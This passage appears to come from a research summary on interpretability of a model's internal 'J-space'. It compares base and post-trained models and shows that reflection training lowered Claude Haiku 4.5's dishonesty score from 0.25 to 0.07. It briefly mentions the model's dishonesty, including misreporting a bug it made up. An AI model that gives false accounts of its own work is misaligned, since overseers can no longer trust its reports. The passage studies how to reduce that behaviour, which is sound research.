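Post-training mainly changed what appeared in the J-space. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of these trials in the post-trained model and 17% in the base model. In another prompt, a user reported taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and feeling no more pain. While processing the user's sentence, the post-trained model had "safe" in its J-space for the normal dose and "dangerous" for the overdose, while the base model had "pain", "now" and "feels" for both. These comparisons rely on readouts, so they don't show whether the base model's silent reasoning depends on the J-space as much as the post-trained model's does.

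Changing the contents of a model's J-space can change its behaviour. Reflection training made Claude Haiku 4.5 more honest. The researchers gave the original model principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, and had it write the reflections, but left the principles out of the training examples. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the model's J-space during uninterrupted tasks. Training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, and removing the implanted directions raised the score to 0.22, undoing more than 80% of the improvement.

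A few directions thus carried most of the effect of this training, but the training changed a disposition rather than a capability. Haiku could presumably already write honestly about a bug it had made up, and training made it more likely to do so. To test a capability the same way, researchers could train a model only to name the hidden step when someone interrupts a two-hop question, then check whether it answers more two-hop questions correctly when uninterrupted.
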